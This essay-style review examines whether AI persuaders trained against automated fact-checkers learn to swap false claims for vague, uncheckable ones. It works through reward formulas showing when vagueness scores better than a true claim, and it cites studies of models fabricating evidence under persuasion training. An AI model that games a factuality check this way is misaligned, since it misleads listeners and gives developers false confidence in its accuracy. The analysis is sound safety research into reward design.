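# Vague and uncheckable claims in AI persuasion trained against fact-checking

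## Persuasive models, fact-checking and the question of vague claims

AI persuasion is the use of a language model, a program that generates text, to change what people believe or which policies they support. A model prompted or trained for this purpose is called a *persuader*. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political position before and after discussing it with a persuader for a few minutes. Campaigns and charities could use persuaders, but a persuader that relies on false statements does more harm the better it persuades.

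One remedy is to train the persuader against an automated fact-checker. The developer still rewards the persuader for changing minds but penalizes it whenever the checker finds a claim false. This training might make the persuader more truthful. But because a fact-checker can judge only claims that are specific enough to check, the training might also teach the persuader to argue in terms too general to be checked.

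### Training a model to persuade

The usual way to train a persuasive model is reinforcement learning. The model produces many replies, each reply gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For a persuasive model, the reward is belief change, meaning how far the listener has moved toward the target position by the end of the conversation.

Human listeners are slow and cost money, so developers often use a second language model to simulate the listener. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such a training environment in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. Because a single score at the end of a long exchange gives little information about which moves were effective, they take three measurements from the simulated listener's internal probabilities at every turn. A less expensive technique does not retrain the persuader.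 A separate reward model learns from past conversations to predict belief change, the persuader drafts a dozen or so replies, and the system sends the one with the highest predicted change.

A reward for belief change does not account for truth. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on the outcome alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward reinforced any strategy associated with larger belief shifts, acceptable or not. The resulting behaviour included fabrication, which came from both deception and hallucination (fluent but false output).

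### Checking claims automatically

An automated fact-checker starts with *claim extraction*, in which a language model reads a message and lists the claims to check. The system then looks for evidence on each claim, often by searching the web, and judges the claim true, false or, if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, inconclusive. *Claim-level accuracy* is the share of checked claims that the checker finds true. A *factuality reward* is a training signal that rises with claim-level accuracy or falls with the number of false claims.

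Statements that the extraction step skips don't affect the score. Only some statements in a message are checkable claims, meaning they are specific enough for a checker to settle with the available evidence. The *checkable share* is the number of checkable claims divided by the total number of statements. Claim-level accuracy doesn't measure this share. A message with ten statements scores 100% whether it contains one checkable claim or ten, as long as those claims are true.

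### Persuasion, claim counts and accuracy

The case for a factuality reward rests largely on *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's body for testing advanced AI. The three experiments involved 42,357 British adults, counted as 76,977 participants because some took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation; most of its members chatted with a model about something like cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage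 points.

Some factors thought to make models more persuasive had little effect. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.43 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points. By comparison, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, which the researchers attributed to the later training OpenAI had given it. The researchers also fine-tuned open models on successful past conversations, which did almost nothing. Using a reward model to choose the best of at least 12 drafts added 2.3 points to the same models, whose effect had been 7.3, but only about 0.6 to commercial ones.

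The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers randomly assigned each persuasive conversation one of eight prompts, including ones that called for storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values, and one that simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective prompt told the model to lead with facts, evidence and research findings. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% larger than the 8.3 points for the simple instruction.

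The common factor among these levers was the number of fact-checkable claims. Prompts that yielded more claims persuaded more (a correlation of 0.77, though with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99), and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Across all conditions, claim counts accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among commercial models. The researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself, so these results do not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. A prompt that asks for evidence also changes a message's length and tone.

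The researchers counted whatever GPT-4o extracted from a message as a fact-checkable claim. They told it to extract every claim in its most complete form, keeping any country, date, source and qualification, and to leave out the very obvious. Each claim had to make sense on its own. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted any score above 50 as accurate. The checker had no way to answer "cannot tell", so it had to give a number even to claims it could not settle, and a score of exactly 50 counted as inaccurate. The accuracy figures excluded conversations without any claims.

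This procedure found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or about 0.7 per message. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages, and their average judgments correlated with the machine's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. This is good evidence that the figures reliably measure the checkable part of the messages. Neither the machine nor the fact-checkers counted uncheckable statements, so the checkable share of these conversations is unknown.

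Overall the checker rated 81% of claims accurate. The figure was lower where persuasion was higher. GPT-4o of March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time under the information prompt and 78% under the others, and GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The effects of training point the same way:

| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
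|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models fine-tuned on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The researchers also selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, against 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, against 16%.

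The study found little evidence that false claims are themselves persuasive. In one arm of the second experiment, the researchers told a model to make up evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasive effect did not increase, although such a small change in accuracy makes this a weak test. The regressions point the same way. In the third experiment, each claim was associated with about 0.31 points of persuasion, but inaccurate claims were associated with 0.30 points less, so a false claim added roughly nothing. AISI's plain-language account of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that inaccuracy may rise because a model that packs in more information runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material.

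*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found that commercial models were more persuasive than people, including championship debaters and professional canvassers. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one group of models to human message length and typing speed, the count fell to about 12 and the advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which does not fit easily with the earlier regressions. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader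 had lied or made things up.

The fall in accuracy, however, may be specific to the models of 2025. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the information prompt to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in conversations with 1,500 British adults, and reran the same fact-checking procedure. The model made 2.01 claims per message, and 95.7% of them scored as accurate. More than half of the claims that failed (284 of 545) scored exactly 50. The two researchers compare the 2.01 claims per message with the earlier average of 0.7 and think the newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference. That comparison is not quite fair, because the 0.7 covers all eight prompts. Under the information prompt, GPT-4o of March 2025 had already made more than 25 claims per conversation of about seven messages, which is more per message than the newer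 model made. The rise in accuracy under the same prompt, from 62% to 95.7%, is much stronger evidence of a difference between the models, even allowing for different issues and a later state of the web. But nobody had trained the newer model further on belief change, and the experiment does not show how such training would affect it. Of the 1,500 conversations, 52 contained no checkable claim and, as before, were excluded from the accuracy figure.

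### Why developers add a factuality reward, and what it may miss

These results make a factuality reward seem like the natural way to correct false claims. Rewarding belief change favours a high volume of claims, which seems to bring errors with it. Listeners do not catch the errors, so the correction has to come from whoever builds the persuader. If false claims add nothing to persuasion, as the 2025 regressions suggest, a developer can penalise them and lose little persuasiveness. The automatic fact-checking procedure that scored replies after training can score them just as easily during training.

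If a model makes false claims because it has run out of reliable facts, penalizing those claims does not give it new facts. It can write less, but the trouble is that it can also replace the false claims with statements that the checker never scores.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a persuader argues that the town of Northgate should give schoolchildren free bus passes. Fares there went up by 10% last year, and when the council tried out free passes, school attendance rose by 3%. The persuader might write:

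> Bus fares in Northgate rose by 10% last year. The council's own trial of free passes raised school attendance by 30%. Every child deserves that chance.

Or it might write:

> Bus fares in Northgate rose by 10% last year. Studies show large gains in attendance when buses are free. Every child deserves that chance.

In the message with the statistic, the checker extracts two claims, rates the one about fares true and the one about attendance false, and reports a claim-level accuracy of 50%. In the message with the studies, it may extract only the claim about fares and report 100%, even though the share of checkable statements has fallen from two in three to one in three. Such a fall is *drift* when training with a factuality reward causes it.

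Suppose instead that the checker picks up the sentence about studies. It names no study or place, and "large" has no threshold. A search would turn up the Northgate trial, in which attendance did rise, and the verdict would be inconclusive or even mostly true. No evidence could show that the sentence is false. Yet a parent who reads it may get much the same mistaken idea of what free passes achieve as one who reads the 30% figure. Unattributed generalities like this are one type of uncheckable statement. Others include predictions, counterfactuals and statistics without a source.

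Whether training would favour vague claims depends on how much less persuasive they are than specific ones. The persuaders that moved people most also made the most checkable claims, which is some reason to expect a loss. If the loss is large, the reward for belief change will favour specific claims and the factuality reward will train the model to make them accurate, but if it is small, vagueness will be the easier way to a high score. The experiments above don't settle this, because none of them replaced a precise false claim with a vague one and measured the difference in persuasion.

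## Working out what the reward pays for

A persuader in training can keep a false claim, correct it, delete it or make it vague. Training favours the option with the highest total reward, which is the belief change plus any factuality reward. The factuality reward can be calculated, but the persuasion reward depends on how well vague statements persuade, and the only evidence on that is experimental and mostly indirect.

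### How a vague statement escapes the score

A vague statement can go unscored if claim extraction skips it, or if the checker's verdict is inconclusive and the scoring rule excludes inconclusive verdicts.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduces an automatic metric for long answers that deliberately skips uncheckable claims. It extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the times, places and other details that identify it, and checks them against Google results. It ignores advice, fiction and opinion. Earlier metrics extracted everything, so they penalized models for sentences that nobody could check, such as one comparing a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. In text written by GPT-4, VeriScore found 2.08 claims per sentence of biography and 0.03 per sentence of creative fiction. This rule is sensible for grading a model that isn't being trained against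 the metric. A model that is being trained against it can avoid being checked by arguing from values, advice and loose generalities, which give VeriScore almost as little to grade as a short story does.

Inconclusive verdicts are common even when models have no incentive to make uncheckable claims. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims from ordinary model answers against search results. The evidence supported 176 of the claims (55%) and contradicted nine (2.8%). The other 135 were inconclusive. Some were too general, such as a claim that a systematic review on nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, which didn't identify the review. For others, the search results didn't mention some part of the claim or didn't connect its parts. Dropping the inconclusive claims would give these answers an accuracy of 95% (176 of 185), while counting them as unsupported would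 give 55%. Song and colleagues counted them as unsupported because contradictions were so rare.

### A message with ten claims

Suppose the Northgate persuader writes a longer message with ten checkable claims, six true and four false, and the checker makes no mistakes. Let T be the number of checked claims, S the number of true ones and F the number of false ones. The simplest factuality reward is claim-level accuracy, S/T, which is 0.60 here. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained and compared five published methods for making models more factual. One of them, FLAME, ranks candidate answers by S/T to decide which ones the model should imitate.

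If the persuader makes one false claim vague and the vague version escapes the score, six of the nine remaining claims are true and the score rises to 0.67. If it replaces the false claim with a true one, seven of ten are true and the score rises to 0.70. Both changes pay, and the true claim pays slightly more. In general a true replacement gives (S + 1)/T and a vague one gives S/(T − 1), so the gap between them is

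(S + 1)/T − S/(T − 1) = (T − S − 1)/(T(T − 1)) = (F − 1)/(T(T − 1)).

If four of ten claims are false, correcting one gives a score of 7/10, while making it vague gives 6/9, a gap of about 0.03. If only one is false, correcting it gives 10/10 and making it vague gives 9/9, so there is no gap. The reward therefore gives the persuader the least reason to choose truth over vagueness when the message is almost free of false claims.

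The same calculation gives different results for other rewards. The last row of the table covers a vague statement that the extraction step picks up but the checker cannot verify or refute.

| Reward | As written | One false claim made vague | One false claim deleted | One false claim replaced by a true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/T, inconclusive claims dropped | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Penalty of 1 for each false claim | −4 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
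| S/(1 + T), inconclusive claims dropped | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| S/T, inconclusive claims counted as unsupported | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

If a reward subtracts a fixed amount for each false claim, then correcting a false claim, deleting it or making it too vague to check all remove one penalty, however many false claims the message contains. Which of the three the persuader learns therefore depends only on how much each one changes beliefs. A message with no checkable claims incurs no penalty, which is the best possible result on this part of the reward.

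**Adding one to the denominator.** Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used S/(1 + T) as the main term of their reward. The extra 1 prevents division by zero when a message contains no claims, and gives such a message a score of 0. Amatya and colleagues point out that it also gives longer lists of claims a higher score at the same accuracy. A message that is 60% accurate scores 0.50 with five claims, 0.55 with ten and 0.59 with a hundred.

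In the Northgate message, a true replacement now scores F/(T(T + 1)) more than a vague one, which is 4/110 or about 0.04. When only one false claim is left, the difference shrinks to 1/110, less than 0.01. A true replacement always scores higher under this reward, but other parts of the reward can easily outweigh the difference. Chen and colleagues saw a related problem with rewarding accuracy alone, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty facts without an error. They added terms for detail and relevance to counter it.

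If inconclusive claims count as unsupported, a vague statement stays in the denominator. Blurring a false claim into "Studies show large gains in attendance" then leaves the score at 0.60, provided the checker extracts that sentence. Deleting the claim still raises the score to 0.67, and so does replacing it with a statement so vague that the extraction step skips it, such as "Every child deserves that chance", because skipped statements aren't scored.

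The rule also gives a true claim the same label as a false one when the search finds no evidence for it. If the only record of the Northgate trial is in the council's minutes, a persuader that reports the trial correctly may lose as much reward as one that invents a figure. Amatya and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the source checked. When they rechecked biographical claims against the person's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported.

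### When the persuader is unsure

These sums assume that the persuader has a true claim ready and that the checker will accept it. In practice a specific claim only has some probability q of passing. Under S/T, the expected score with the specific claim is (S + q)/T. This beats the vague version's S/(T − 1) only when

q > S/(T − 1).

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the other claims in the message, so a specific claim is worth making only if its probability of passing the fact-check is higher than that. In the Northgate message, this threshold is 67%. For the last false claim, it is 100% because all the other claims are true, so any doubt makes vagueness the better choice. The threshold rises as training makes the persuader more accurate, so claims that would once have increased the reward can later reduce it. If the reward is S/(1 + T), the threshold is S/T, which is 60% in the example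 and 90% for the last false claim.

The doubt can come from the persuader's own ignorance or from the checker's mistakes, and checkers are wrong more often when they reject claims than when they accept them. Two members of Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A persuader risks a wrong rejection only when it makes a checkable claim, so under a flat penalty a true, checkable claim earns less on average than a vague statement.

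A developer can set this threshold openly instead. KnowRL, another of the five methods, trains on short questions with known answers and gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and +1 for declining to answer. A model that is right with probability q has an expected reward of 3q − 1 for answering, so answering earns more than declining only when q is above two thirds. The developer knows this threshold, and it stays fixed as the model improves. With S/T, a vague statement works like declining to answer without saying so, and its effect on the reward depends on the rest of the message.

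### How much persuasion a vague statement has to keep

To compare the score with persuasion, suppose the total reward is the belief change in points plus 20 times S/T. The weight of 20 is arbitrary and makes going from 0% to 100% accuracy worth 20 points of belief change. Making one of the four false claims vague then adds 1.3 points to the factuality part, and replacing it with a true claim adds 2.0.

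The persuader gains reward by making the false claim vague unless doing so reduces belief change by more than 1.3 points, which is unlikely. Even if a vague statement persuaded nobody, losing one claim would reduce belief change by about 0.30 points, the amount Hackenburg and colleagues associated with each claim in 2025. The change would then be worthwhile at any weight above 4.5, well below the current 20. The loss of persuasion therefore does little to discourage the persuader from replacing false claims with vague ones.

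The comparison between the vague statement and a true one is closer. With the weight at 20, the vague version earns more only if it persuades better than the true claim by more than 0.67 points. The margin is smaller in longer messages: with 25 claims at the same 60% accuracy, it is 0.3 points. When the persuader is unsure of its specific claim, the vague version can earn more even if it persuades less well. If the specific claim has only an even chance of passing, the vague version in the ten-claim message can persuade up to 0.33 points worse and still earn more on average. So the persuader can drift toward vague statements even if they are generally no more persuasive than specific ones, because in many messages they only need to persuade nearly as well.

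### Evidence from human-written messages

The longest line of research on this comes from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. In *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998), he pooled experiments that compared the same message with and without its sources named. In the 13 cases where nothing else differed, with 2,106 participants, naming the sources made the message more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.07 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.13). This effect is small but not trivial for a persuader. If listeners' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, it comes to between 3 and 4 points, while a whole conversation with an AI persuader moves opinion by roughly 10. Researchers also measured credibility in four of the cases, and its correlation with naming sources was 0.17.

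O'Keefe's later survey, *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), reports similar results for other kinds of explicitness. Across 18 studies, messages that spelled out their premises and supporting information were more persuasive than less complete ones (a correlation of 0.14). Across another 18, messages with a specific recommendation were more persuasive than messages with a general one (0.10). One of these studies compared detailed instructions for dental care with general advice.

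In *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*, O'Keefe explains that details could weaken an argument because each one gives the audience something to object to, while gaps may draw listeners into filling them in for themselves. But listeners may also take a speaker who gives details to be honest and well informed. The pooled results suggest that, on average, explicitness helps persuasion more than it hurts.

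These numbers may not apply directly to a persuader in training, for several reasons. Most of the experiments cited sources that the audience would have respected. Of two studies that used weak sources, one found that citing them was worse than citing nothing, and the other found that it was better. The advantage of stating a conclusion explicitly also seems to disappear in advertising, where the conclusion is obvious anyway (*Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising*, 2010).

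The most important gap concerns numbers. O'Keefe treats the difference between "75%" and "most" as a separate kind of explicitness, the kind closest to replacing "30%" with "large". The 2002 survey gives no pooled result for it, and identifies naming sources and completing arguments as the two forms researchers had studied relatively extensively.

### Hedges

A persuader can also get past the checker with a *hedge*, a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a statement, such as "may" or "some experts say". "Some experts say free passes raise attendance by 30%" is a claim about what experts say, so a checker may accept it after finding one such expert.

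Obvious hedges seem to make people less likely to accept a claim. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI that sometimes gave them wrong descriptions. When the experimenters hedged every wrong description and no correct ones, people accepted 34% of the wrong descriptions instead of 59%, and rated the AI's confidence 50 points lower. When the AI placed hedges using its own measure of uncertainty, there was no significant change. Those hedges fell on 29 wrong descriptions and 13 correct ones, so the comparison was small, and the task was cooperative, with no attempt to persuade. Still, the 25-percentage-point drop in acceptance is large enough that a reward for belief change would probably discourage open hedging.

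Vague claims without hedges avoid that drawback. "Studies show large gains in attendance" sounds certain but commits the persuader to almost nothing. Today's models already tend to sound certain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) analyzed the wording of persuasive messages and found that language models expressed more conviction and hedged less than people who were paid to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans also found fewer hedges in the AI's messages, but fewer words of emphasis too. Adjusting for both did not reduce the AI's advantage, so the rate of hedging doesn't explain it. Neither comparison varied hedges on their own, so we can't tell from them how adding a hedge would affect a given claim.

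### Evidence from AI-written messages

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what makes AI-written arguments work. In its first study, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Another version was told to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, although it still told people that the theory was false. It lowered belief by only 3.8 points. After adjustment for people's initial belief, the difference between the two versions was 7.2 points.

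The researchers assigned the versions at random, so this is good evidence that the facts and arguments caused most of the effect. It is weaker evidence about vagueness, because the instructions removed reasoning along with the facts. A persuader that drifts toward vague claims would keep its line of argument and still mention studies and trials, but leave out the details that a checker needs.

In a third version, which points the other way, the researchers told the model to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, but belief fell by 13.8 points, no less than with the standard version. If every claim added 0.30 points of persuasion, making 8.5 fewer should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference in effect runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of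 6.9. Either claims add less in arguments about conspiracy theories, or later claims in a long conversation add less than early ones.

The comparison with expert humans is consistent with diminishing returns. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 25 fewer claims and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim. Some of that loss may come from the shorter messages and slower replies. A persuader that already makes dozens of claims could probably leave several of them vague and lose little persuasive effect.

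### What the link between claims and persuasion can show

The link between checkable claims and persuasion is still the strongest reason to expect vagueness to make an AI less persuasive. When the researchers in the 2026 study put the number of claims and the number of words into the same model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. Words that carry no checkable claim therefore seem to persuade less. But conversations with many specific claims may also contain many confident generalities, which the researchers did not count, and a correlation can't separate the effects of the two.

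Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link, which have different consequences for drift. Each claim may add some persuasion of its own, in which case a blurred claim probably loses part of its value. More claims may make it more likely that listeners meet an argument that suits them, and a vague version of that argument might still work. Or listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, in which case "Studies show large gains" could count for as much as a precise figure. The value of specifics also depends on what the developer rewards. The same researchers cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their attitudes.

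None of these experiments covers the choice that a penalised persuader most often faces. In O'Keefe's studies, both messages make the same case, but one states it more fully. In Northgate, the choice is between a precise claim that free passes raised attendance by 3% and a vague one that they bring large gains. The precise claim has the advantage of specificity, but the vague one describes a much bigger effect. Where the facts strongly support the persuader's position, a specific true claim is likely to score higher on both accuracy and persuasion, so there is little reason to drift. Where the facts are weak, the vague claim may well persuade better, and a gap of 0.03 in the accuracy score is too small to make up the difference. If that is right, drift should appear first in messages that argue for positions with little evidence.

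## What people do when fact-checkers watch them

Politicians have faced fact-checkers for years and, like AI persuaders in training, can repeat, correct, drop or blur a false claim. Their behaviour is some evidence about which option comes most easily. In the closest study, *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checker, and chose at random which politicians it would check.

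### An experiment on Italian members of parliament

The experiment ran for 16 weeks between March and July 2021 and covered 55 middle-ranking members of parliament (MPs). It left out ministers and party leaders because, according to an earlier version of the study (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2022), checking a prime minister at random might have made Pagella Politica look partisan, whereas almost nobody else was checking the less prominent politicians.

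The researchers collected every statement by these MPs that the main Italian news agencies carried. In each of ten weeks, a machine-learning classifier picked out the checkable statements from the week before, and Pagella Politica identified the incorrect ones. The researchers then drew at random one MP who had made an incorrect statement, and drew one of that MP's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published its verdict on the Monday and tagged the MP in two tweets. The researchers also advertised a video of each fact-check around the parliament building so that the other MPs would know about the checking. They never drew the same MP twice, so Pagella Politica checked ten of the 55 MPs in total. It agreed to publish no other fact-checks of the 55 during the 16 weeks.

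Pagella Politica grades statements on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted "half false" or worse as incorrect. To estimate the effect of a verdict, they compared the change in each checked MP's weekly statements with the change over the same weeks among MPs who had not been checked, then combined the ten comparisons. This method, called difference-in-differences, controls for lasting differences between politicians and for events that affect all of them, such as a busy week in parliament.

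The table gives the averages for the ten checked MPs in the three weeks before the first verdict and the estimated change after a verdict. The figures for uncheckable statements and the two percentages are calculated from the other figures.

| Per MP per week | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements | 0.67 | −0.38 | 0.29 |
| Correct statements | 1.07 | −0.04 | 1.03 |
| All checkable statements | 1.73 | −0.42 | 1.32 |
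| Uncheckable statements | 50.4 | −6.1 | 44.3 |
| All statements | 52.2 | −6.5 | 45.6 |
| Accuracy of checkable statements | 62% | | 78% |
| Checkable share | 3.3% | | 2.9% |

Incorrect statements fell by more than half, and the effect lasted at least eight weeks. Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, but only because the MPs made fewer false statements, not because they made more true ones. Voters still benefited because they heard fewer falsehoods. The number of correct statements gives no sign that the MPs had started checking their facts, though someone who saw only the accuracy figure might conclude that they had.

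### Silence or vagueness

Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that MPs tend to replace incorrect statements with either no statements or uncheckable ones, which suggests that they use more ambiguous language to avoid scrutiny. The counts support the claim that MPs said less better than the claim that they switched to uncheckable statements. Uncheckable statements rose from 96.7% to 97.1% of everything the MPs said, but each MP made about six fewer of them a week. Their share rose only because they fell by 12% while checkable statements fell by 24%. If both had fallen at the same rate, each MP would have made about 1.5 checkable statements a week instead of 1.3, a difference of one statement every five weeks.

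The data cannot rule out that MPs turned their false claims into vague ones. An MP who replaced every incorrect statement they stopped making with a vague one would add only 0.38 uncheckable statements a week to the usual 50. The estimate for all statements has a standard error of 3.4, which is too large to detect that change. Testing whether MPs became vaguer would require comparing what an MP said about the same subject before and after the verdict, but the study only counts statements.

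Only the fall in incorrect statements is clearly different from zero. The fall in all statements is significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in checkable statements is not significant (−0.42, with a standard error of 0.39). The study found no change in correct statements, but that estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 0.6 fewer a week to 0.5 more, compared with an average of one.

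MPs' statements may also be a poor model for an AI persuader's. About 97 in 100 were uncheckable before anyone intervened, since much of what politicians tell news agencies is opinion, reaction and announcement. An AI persuader told to use evidence starts out making dozens of checkable claims in a conversation, so it has much more room to shift toward uncheckable ones.

### Ten politicians and twenty false statements

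The experiment treated only ten politicians, so the baseline is small. The averages in the table amount to 52 checkable statements from ten MPs over three weeks, 32 correct and 20 incorrect. The published means and standard deviations imply that one MP made seven of the 20 incorrect statements in a single week.

MPs could enter the draw only after a week with an incorrect statement. Ordinary weeks tend to follow bad ones, so some improvement was likely anyway. To test this, the researchers reassigned each verdict to another MP in the same week's draw, using 1,100 different combinations. These stand-ins also made fewer incorrect statements afterwards, but the real fall was more than twice their average, and none of the 1,100 combinations produced a larger one. The verdicts therefore probably had an effect, though its size is less certain. When the researchers compared the checked MPs only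 with others who could have been drawn that week, the fall shrank from 0.38 to 0.27 incorrect statements, which would mean accuracy rose to about 72% instead of 78%.

Results from a pilot study and a set of ordinary, non-random fact-checks were in the same direction as those of the main experiment. The three samples together contain 86 politicians, 20 of whom received a negative verdict, and 62,918 statements. Only 2,257 statements (3.6%) were checkable, and 80% of those were not incorrect. The ten MPs in the main experiment therefore began well below the usual accuracy and ended close to it, as expected if verdicts deter inaccurate statements and accuracy also recovers by itself after a bad week.

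### Why the MPs responded

The reasons matter here because a model responds only to its reward, while an MP has many motives. Mattozzi and colleagues considered four explanations.

MPs seem to have responded to their own verdicts, and not to other people's or to a reminder that fact-checkers exist. The advertising reached the unchecked MPs as well, and a checked MP's colleagues in the same party or on the same parliamentary committee did not change their behaviour.

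The MPs might also have made honest mistakes and learned from the correction. They would then probably take more care, and perhaps make more correct statements. The study did not find an increase in correct statements, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the estimate is imprecise and an MP who learns that a figure is wrong may just stop using it.

The researchers doubt that the checked MPs expected more checks, because Pagella Politica rarely returns to politicians of this rank. Of the 55 MPs, 31 had received a negative verdict and only 11 had received more than one, with a median gap of 98 days between verdicts.

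The researchers favour the explanation that each further negative verdict harms a politician more than the last, because voters lose patience or the politician's career or self-image suffers. Their evidence is that MPs with a negative verdict in the previous year responded more strongly (0.36 of a standard deviation, against 0.22 for the rest). But only two of the ten checked MPs had such a verdict, and one of them was the MP with seven incorrect statements in a week. The comparison therefore depends too heavily on one person to establish why politicians respond.

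The researchers note that, whatever the motive, the effect on voters depends on how persuasive unverifiable statements are. If they persuade less than verifiable ones, switching to them does some good.

### Letters to American legislators

In an older experiment, *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested the threat of a fact-check. In the autumn of 2012, they randomly divided 1,169 state legislators into three groups. The legislators came from nine US states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local partner. Before the November election, one group received three letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election, with examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". A placebo group received letters that described a study of campaign accuracy but did not mention fact-checkers. The third group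 received nothing.

The researchers then recorded whether anybody publicly challenged a legislator's accuracy, either in a news article or through a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse. Five legislators in the warned group (1.3%) were challenged, compared with 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The difference is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.028), but it is based on 27 challenged legislators, and a simpler exact test gives a p-value just under 0.07.

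Like the Italian researchers, Nyhan and Reifler checked whether the legislators had simply started saying less. Warned legislators appeared in about as many news articles as the others and had websites of about the same size, so the letters seem to have changed what they said rather than how much.

The researchers measured whether legislators were caught making false claims, but not what they said instead. A legislator who replaced a false figure with a generality would avoid being caught, as would one who looked up the right figure. In a footnote, Nyhan and Reifler thank a reviewer for suggesting that legislators may have made fewer specific claims, and they leave testing this to later work. A flat penalty for each false claim also fails to distinguish vague claims from accurate ones.

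The study's figures offer weak evidence that the letters did not push many legislators into generalities. If they had, PolitiFact would have had fewer specific claims to rate, and ratings of every kind should have become rarer. But 2.0% of the warned legislators received a rating of some kind, against 2.3% of the others, even though the share with a bad rating was 1.0% against 1.8%. PolitiFact rated only 26 legislators in the whole study, so a handful of cases could reverse the pattern.

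### Vagueness and deniable lies in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely tell what politicians would have said if fact-checkers hadn't been watching. A laboratory game removes that problem because the experimenter knows the truth and decides which messages a player can send.

In *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011), pairs of people decided in turn whether to contribute to a shared good. Only the leader, who moved first, knew whether the good had a low, intermediate or high value. At the intermediate value, both players gained if both contributed, but each did better by not contributing. Leaders therefore had a reason to hide an intermediate value, because admitting it risked losing the follower's contribution.

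When the rules required precise messages, leaders in this position frequently lied and exaggerated the value. When the rules allowed vague messages, they sent vague ones instead. They did so mainly when the value was intermediate, so followers could have inferred the value from a vague message. Followers did not seem to do this, and contributions held up.

The leaders moved from lies to vagueness although no fact-checker took part in the game, so at least some of them seem to prefer vagueness when both would serve their purpose. The vague messages also worked, in that followers cooperated about as the leaders wanted. This is more direct evidence that vagueness can work than the comparisons of explicit and inexplicit arguments that O'Keefe collected, because leaders who sent a vague message could have lied instead. But the game was simple, and the only question in it was the value of one quantity.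 By contrast, someone who hears an argument about bus fares can ask which studies support it, check another source, or remember a previous disappointment.

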